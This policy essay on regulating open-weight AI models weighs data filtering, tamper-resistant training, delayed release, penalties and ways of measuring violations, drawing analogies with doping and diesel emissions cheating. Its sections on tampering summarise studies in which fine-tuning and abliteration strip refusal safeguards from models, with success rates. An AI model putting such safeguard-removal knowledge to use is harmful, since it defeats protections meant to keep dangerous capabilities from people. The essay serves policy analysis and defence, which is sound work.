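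A regulator should require tests of what hazardous information a finished model contains, and of how much training it takes to add the rest, rather than accept filtering as proof that the information is absent. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues still found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving a large dataset may leave most of its facts in the remaining half.

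### Training models to resist tampering

Another approach is to simulate attacks while training the model, then adjust its weights so that the attacks stop working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) introduced a well-known version called TAR and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first circulated in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how easily such results could mislead. They repeated the original attacks on TAR and an earlier defence, using the developers' own models and code. Changing only the random order of the training examples, over five attempts, broke both defences in some runs. Small changes to the attack settings or the wording of the test could also reverse the result.

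Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A common rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts. A regulator could similarly require developers to state which attacks a model withstood, how many times testers tried them and what the attempts cost. The testers should choose some of the attacks after the developer has finished the defence, so the developer cannot prepare the model only for the test.

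Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic attempt in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, usually trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, one model readily answered harmful requests, but its general score fell from 59% to 18%, so its answers might have been of little use.

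Every model, including five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The version protected by TAR did best among those five, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before an attack, its general score was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Few developers or users would accept that loss.

Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to modify. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make models refuse, so their results do not contradict the findings on filtered data.

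Defences did better against weaker attacks. In one trial, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned for this attack, reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it made almost no difference against the full attack. Such defences could therefore be worth requiring to help honest companies whose data contains a little harmful material, even though they would not stop a determined attacker.

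Attackers may not need fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against two simple methods that involve no further training, one of them abliteration. The methods raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test.

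Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 versions of the attack worked, so the highest figures overstate what a single attempt would achieve, although a few well-chosen versions produced most of the effect. TAR held up better than SEAM. In one test on a model with 8 billion weights, abliteration succeeded on 26% of requests against TAR and 73% against SEAM. The developers of both defences had concentrated on fine-tuning, and the harmful knowledge was still in the weights, where another method could reach it. Adding abliteration to the simulated attacks reduced success rates by 10–20%, but many requests still succeeded.

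### Delaying or withholding the weights

Keeping the weights private prevents outsiders from making either kind of modification to them, provided nobody steals them. The other measures have narrower effects.

| Measure | Effect on refusal removal | Effect on capability unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a modified copy | Measures what removal would expose | Measures what an attacker could add, if testers try to add it |
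| Filtering training data | Leaves refusals just as easy to remove, but less knowledge behind them | Makes missing knowledge costlier to add |
| Tamper-resistant training | Helps against weak or accidental changes | Some versions try to block relearning, but none has proved durable |
| Withholding weights | Prevents it | Prevents it |

Withholding weights also harms lawful users more than any other option. With open weights, a hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study it without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent safety researchers examine a system nearly as capable as the best of its time. Open release also prevents a few companies from controlling all access to advanced AI.

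A developer cannot take back a flawed open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

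A staged release is a compromise in which the developer first gives a small group access, then offers the model as an online service, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. This should reveal unexpected uses and accidental harms, but it is less likely to reveal planned misuse, because someone with a harmful purpose can wait for the weights.

Developers could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on their own servers. This slows the model down because every answer requires communication between the two parts. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Encrypting the whole model would avoid that problem, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights, and leading models have thousands of times more.

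How much time a delay gains depends on what other developers publish. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 12 months. By December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed one. If one developer holds back a model for six months, a rival may well publish an equally capable one before the delay ends. A national regulator would have little effect on open models as a whole unless other countries, particularly China, imposed similar delays.

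The short lag also makes closed models a useful early warning. If a closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a regulator can expect an open one to do so within months and should start preparing before anybody submits the open model for testing. A coordinated six-month delay would give software companies time to repair many of those flaws. It would help much less against biological threats, because developing vaccines and building disease surveillance can take years.

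Even permanently withholding a model would not keep its capabilities scarce forever, because training an equivalent model gets cheaper. The forum post gives the example of Evo 2, which was trained on genomes at an estimated cost of $10 million. At the faster rate of decline, training a model of that size would cost less than $100,000 in about four years. With hardware improvements alone, reaching that price would take more than a decade. Any delay a regulator imposes should therefore come with a plan that states which defences must be ready before the weights are released and who is responsible for building them.

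## Setting penalties and measuring how often a ban is broken

Tamper-resistant training can make a model harder to alter. Legal penalties can further discourage people from altering it, but only if they think they might get caught. When a violation is hard to detect, lawmakers may try to compensate with a very large penalty. Whether that works depends on what share of violators investigators catch, and calculating that share requires an estimate of the violations that tests miss.

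### How large a penalty would need to be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a gamble. If the gain is $G$, the penalty is $F$ and the chance of punishment is $p$, breaking the rule loses money on average when

$$pF > G.$$

A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, would then obey.

Suppose that breaking a ban brings in $100,000 and offenders have a 2% chance of being punished. To make violations unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million, or 50 times the gain. If investigators could raise the chance to 20%, a penalty above $500,000 would be enough.

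Someone with only $200,000 cannot pay either amount. A $5 million fine costs that person no more than a $200,000 one, so fines alone would deter them only if the chance of punishment were above 50%. The EPA ran into this limit on ability to pay when it penalised PPEI, the maker of delete tunes. Prison can deter people without money, but only if the police can identify them. An anonymous uploader abroad has almost no chance of being punished, so even a huge penalty does little to deter them.

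False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make it risky to obey. If an innocent person has a chance $q$ of punishment, the condition becomes

$$(p-q)F > G.$$

With a 0.5% chance of punishing the innocent, the penalty in the example would have to rise from $5 million to about $6.7 million. A ruinous penalty may also make tribunals more reluctant to convict. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, they must consider the seriousness of the allegation when deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

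Research on actual offenders suggests that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the penalty does. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in a 2013 review, and found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences prevents much crime. In Becker's formula, by contrast, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment. Much of the research concerns ordinary crime, though, and a company with lawyers and accountants may behave more as Becker assumed.

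### What offenders lose

ICCT puts Volkswagen's fines, penalties and settlements at more than $34 billion, or about $3,100 for each of the 11 million cars with the software. If managers had foreseen the full bill and expected a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the expected cost would have been about $310 a car. Cheating would still have been profitable if it saved more than that per car.

Some of Volkswagen's payments went towards reducing pollution, including $2 billion for electric car charging and nearly $3 billion for American states to cut diesel emissions. The company also had to buy back or fix its American cars and pay a fine, which the campaign group Transport & Environment puts at $1.45 billion. A fine alone would have left those cars on the road. The group wants carmakers to pay for repairing or scrapping high-emitting cars in Europe too, and cites a projection of 81,000 further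 premature deaths from suspect diesels.

Sports bodies can take back the gain by cancelling an athlete's results, and they can also suspend the athlete. In France, 32% of the 89 sanctions that athletes received or accepted in 2025 were suspensions of four years or more, according to the national anti-doping agency (AFLD, 2026). A suspension that long would end many athletes' careers, but it would have very little effect on one who has already retired.

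He Jiankui received a fine, a prison sentence and a lifetime ban from working in assisted reproduction for illegally editing embryos. The prison sentence and the ban, unlike the fine, did not depend on what he could afford.

Penalties also need officials who are ready to impose them. A new World Anti-Doping Code takes effect on 1 January 2027, but in early December more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for it, WADA's president told Euronews (*WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect*, 2026).

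A ban on safeguard removal would need different penalties for different people. Most uploaders give their models away and gain mainly reputation or satisfaction, so the threat of losing an account might deter some of them. If a business sells access to a modified model, a court can confiscate the revenue and also impose a fine. Someone planning a biological attack already risks life in prison, so an extra penalty for altering a model would hardly deter them.

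### Informants and leniency

Informants can raise the chance of punishment even if testing doesn't improve. Much of the evidence of state-run doping in Russia came from insiders, including the runner Yuliya Stepanova, whom officials had earlier banned because of her blood passport. She could describe who organised the doping, which a blood profile would not reveal.

The International Testing Agency (ITA) runs anti-doping programmes for more than 75 sports federations and event organisers. ITA says reports through its confidential platform rose by 68% in 2024. The increase is only weak evidence that the platform works, because better publicity or more doping could also have caused it.

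Evidence on paying informants is better in corporate fraud. In a 2010 study of large American cases, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Informants in healthcare can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap is large.

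A regulator could pay for such rewards out of fines on businesses. It would need a separate budget for tips about people who give modified models away, since those people may have no money to recover. Rewards could also tempt someone to upload a model in another person's name and then report them, so a tip should be grounds for an investigation but not enough to prove a violation.

Leniency encourages offenders to inform on each other. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, officials can suspend up to three-quarters of an athlete's ban in return for substantial help in exposing others. The best evidence that leniency works comes from price-fixing. In 1993 the US government began offering automatic amnesty to the first company to confess, if no investigation had started. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that discoveries of cartels rose at first and then fell below their earlier level,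 as one would expect if leniency exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

Price-fixing requires several companies, so offering leniency to the first to confess makes each one worry that another will. Someone who alters a model alone has no accomplice who could confess. Leniency would be more useful when a business commissions a modified model from a producer, because either could report the other.

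### Keeping evidence until tests improve

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored samples from every Games since Athens 2004, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. It kept them for eight years at first, and has kept them for ten since Rio 2016. Before Tokyo 2020, it also approved up to $5 million to store samples that other organizations had collected ahead of the Games.

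Testers took 4,800 samples at Beijing in 2008. The IOC later selected 1,053 of them for reanalysis, which had led to 65 cases by August 2017, according to German Sport University Cologne's *IOC - Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012*. Reanalysis of samples from London 2012 found 73 violations, and athletes lost 31 medals as a result. ITA (2022) attributes the detection of most of those violations to a scientific advance made after the Games.

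The retesting programme for Rio 2016 was almost complete in January 2026, with only ten positive results (ITA, 2026). Fewer athletes may have doped. But the original tests had also improved by then, which left less for retests to find, and some dopers may have switched to methods that tests still can't detect.

Stored evidence can greatly reduce the penalty needed for deterrence. Suppose an offender has a 2% chance of being punished now and, if not punished now, a 10% chance later. The combined chance is $1 - 0.98 \times 0.90$, or 11.8%, so the penalty needed falls from 50 times the gain to about 8.5 times. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people worry less about a punishment that may arrive in eight years. The law must also allow cases to be brought that late. ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) notes that the limitation period was eight years for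 samples from London but is ten for those collected since 2015.

A platform that hosts AI models could keep a secure copy of each model an uploader deletes, along with the account records, and scan the copy again when detection improves. The file would not deteriorate as blood samples do. But this would preserve evidence only of models that somebody had uploaded.

### Why positive tests undercount doping

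Laboratories reported positive results for 0.80% of the 288,865 samples they analysed in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. The rate was 0.78% in 2024. Neither figure estimates the share of athletes who dope, because tests miss many dopers, some athletes give several samples, and officials choose many of the people they test. Deccan Herald's *Doping woes* (2025) reports that 3.6% of India's 7,113 tests in 2024 were positive. The higher rate could mean that doping is more common there or that Indian officials are better at choosing whom to test.

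Asking athletes directly is a poor way to measure how many of them dope. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of elite German athletes in which 0.2% admitted doping when asked directly, but an estimated 6.8% did so when the survey concealed each person's answer. About 7% admitted using illegal drugs under either method, so they seem to have been especially afraid to admit doping.

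### The survey at two competitions in 2011

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) reports the best-known survey that concealed answers in this way. It covered 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete said whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete said whether they themselves had knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months by using a prohibited substance or method. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no" and could not know which question an athlete had answered.

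They could still estimate the total. Of 1,000 athletes, about 333 would get the birthday question, and about 167 of those would answer yes. If 457 athletes answered yes altogether, the other 290 must have come from the 667 who got the doping question, a rate of about 43%. In general, if a share $\lambda$ of all athletes answer yes, the estimated share who doped is roughly

$$\pi = \frac{\lambda - 1/6}{2/3}.$$

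The survey's estimates were 43.6% at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that 0.5% and 3.6% of official tests at the same events were positive.

Petróczi, who had worked on the original survey, later published much lower figures from a second questionnaire used at the same events. It gave athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. The resulting estimates of doping were 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games.

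The second questionnaire also showed that many athletes had not followed the instructions. About 6% of athletes should have chosen the answer "0 or 5", regardless of how many had doped, but 13% of those at the World Championships did. Petróczi and colleagues estimated that 32% of athletes there had answered incorrectly, and argued that the same problem could have distorted the first survey.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, defended the higher figures. They noted that the second questionnaire put dietary supplement use at the Pan-Arab Games at 8.6%, while other research suggests about 70%. Athletes had to count true statements in their heads, so they may have missed some. A model that allowed for this fitted the same answers about as well and put doping at 37% and 40%. After testing various assumptions about careless or dishonest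 answers to the first survey, the researchers concluded that at least 30% of athletes at the World Championships and 45% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped.

Careless answers probably explain only part of the gap. If everyone answered the first survey at random, half would say yes and the formula would give 50%, so random answers pull a low estimate up towards 50%. But nearly four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 21% into 43.6%, and random answers could not have pushed the Pan-Arab figure above 50%. Misunderstanding could have pushed it that high, for example if athletes counted permitted medicines as doping.

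The supplement figure casts serious doubt on the lower estimates but does not rule them out. Petróczi and colleagues cite another study in which the two methods gave similar figures for the use of hormone-boosting supplements, 63% and 59%, but put doping at 13% and 55%. The choice of method can evidently change the doping estimate fourfold.

Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, combined 34 studies that used such methods. They estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year and 22.6% had doped at some time. Most of the studies were European and many included athletes below elite level, so these averages do not show that the 2011 figures were wrong. Carelessness was common in these studies too. In those that measured it, an average of 29% of participants had not followed the instructions.

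### The estimate from blood profiles

In *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) used 3,683 blood samples from athletes at the 2011 and 2013 World Championships instead of questionnaires. They combined seven measurements from each sample into a single score, then compared the spread of scores among endurance athletes with the spread in two simulated groups, one with no doping and one in which everyone took small doses of EPO.

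If the real scores lay 18% of the way from the clean group to the doped one, the estimate was 18%. More exactly, Faiss and colleagues plotted the share of athletes at or below each score and calculated

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{area between the clean and observed curves}}{\text{area between the clean and doped curves}}.$$

This does not identify any individual doper, so it can work even when the scores of clean and doped athletes overlap heavily.

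The estimate for endurance athletes was 18% in 2011 and 15% in 2013. Both figures depend on how realistic the simulated groups were. If dopers took larger doses than the simulation assumed, each doper would have shifted the observed curve further, and the method would have overestimated the number of dopers. Faiss and colleagues also had to guess how many athletes had recently trained at altitude in 2011. Estimates for single countries ranged from 0 to 89% that year, but some came from fewer than 20 athletes and had margins of error extending above 100%.

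The blood estimate and the survey could both be roughly right, because they measured different things. The survey covered every prohibited substance and method over a year, so it would include a sprinter who took steroids the previous winter. The blood profiles could detect only blood doping, mostly in the weeks before the event. The true rate of all doping in 2011 is uncertain, but was almost certainly many times the official 0.5%.

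These estimates also give a rough value for the chance of punishment in Becker's formula. Sagoe and colleagues report that about 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes receive a sanction each year. If 14% dope, officials punish at most about 5% of dopers a year, and the penalty must be at least 20 times the gain to deter doping. If 44% dope, officials punish about 1.5%, and the penalty must be nearly 70 times the gain.

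### Measuring emissions from the roadside

Cars are easier to survey than athletes because their emissions can be measured without anyone having to answer questions. A roadside instrument shines light through the exhaust of each passing car. Different gases absorb different wavelengths, so the instrument can measure the ratio of nitrogen oxides to carbon dioxide. Burning a litre of fuel produces a known amount of carbon dioxide, so this ratio gives the nitrogen oxides emitted per litre. A camera reads the number plate, and registration records supply the model and engine.

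Single readings vary a lot, but the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If single readings typically differ from a car model's average by 100%, the average of 400 readings has a typical error of 5%. Analysts can count the registered cars of every model whose average exceeds some threshold. Estimates of how many suspect diesels remain in Europe rely on this kind of count, so they depend heavily on the threshold.

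The spread of readings also helps distinguish a manufacturer's decision from tampering by owners. Suppose 100 cars of one model average 1 gram of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. If every car emits about 1 gram, the cause is probably the design. If 90 cars emit 0.1 grams and ten emit 9.1 grams, the average is the same, but faults or missing parts are much more likely.

### Counting modified models

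A regulator could estimate how many models on public sites have been modified by testing a random sample, regardless of how the models are labeled. If 20 out of 2,000 sampled language models had lost their safeguards, the estimate would be 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Testing only suspicious models would find more violations but, like India's positive rate, would reveal little about the total. The regulator could also buy access to a random sample of commercial chatbots and question them, the nearest equivalent to measuring exhaust at the roadside.

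Neither method covers private use. A survey that conceals individual answers could ask people whether they have removed a model's safeguards, but it would be poor at measuring rare behaviour. If 1% had done so, a survey of 2,000 people using the 2011 method would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the result would be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 50,000 people. Even then, if 5% of respondents answered at random, they would add roughly 2.5 points to the estimate. It would also be hard to choose a fair sample, because nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a model. Surveys would work better in online groups where modifying models is common.

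Reports of crimes involving modified models would help show how much harm these models cause, but not how many people use them harmlessly. The number of reports would also rise if the police became better at recognising when a modified model was involved.

Seized computers could help estimate how much private modification a count of uploads misses. Suppose investigators find 50 modified models on computers seized in criminal cases, and 40 match files that were once on public sites. Public uploads would then account for about 80% of the models in that group. The figure would apply only to people the police had caught, but if it fell to 40% over several years, that would suggest offenders were making more of the models themselves or getting more through private channels.

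Visible uploads could fall even if people were not obeying the ban. Suppose producers upload 340 modified models a month and label 90% of them, so a keyword search finds 306. If a ban led them to label only 20%, the search would find 68, a fall of 78% with no change in the real number. Producers could also move to foreign hosts or share files privately, and users could run a removal tool at home.

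A fall in violations after a ban would be more convincing if random tests, seized computers and undercover purchases all showed it. The regulator would need to start those measurements before the ban took effect and use large samples. World Athletics adopted the blood passport in 2011, and Faiss and colleagues expected to find less doping by 2013. They had samples from more than 1,200 endurance athletes, yet the fall from 18% to 15% was small enough to be due to chance.
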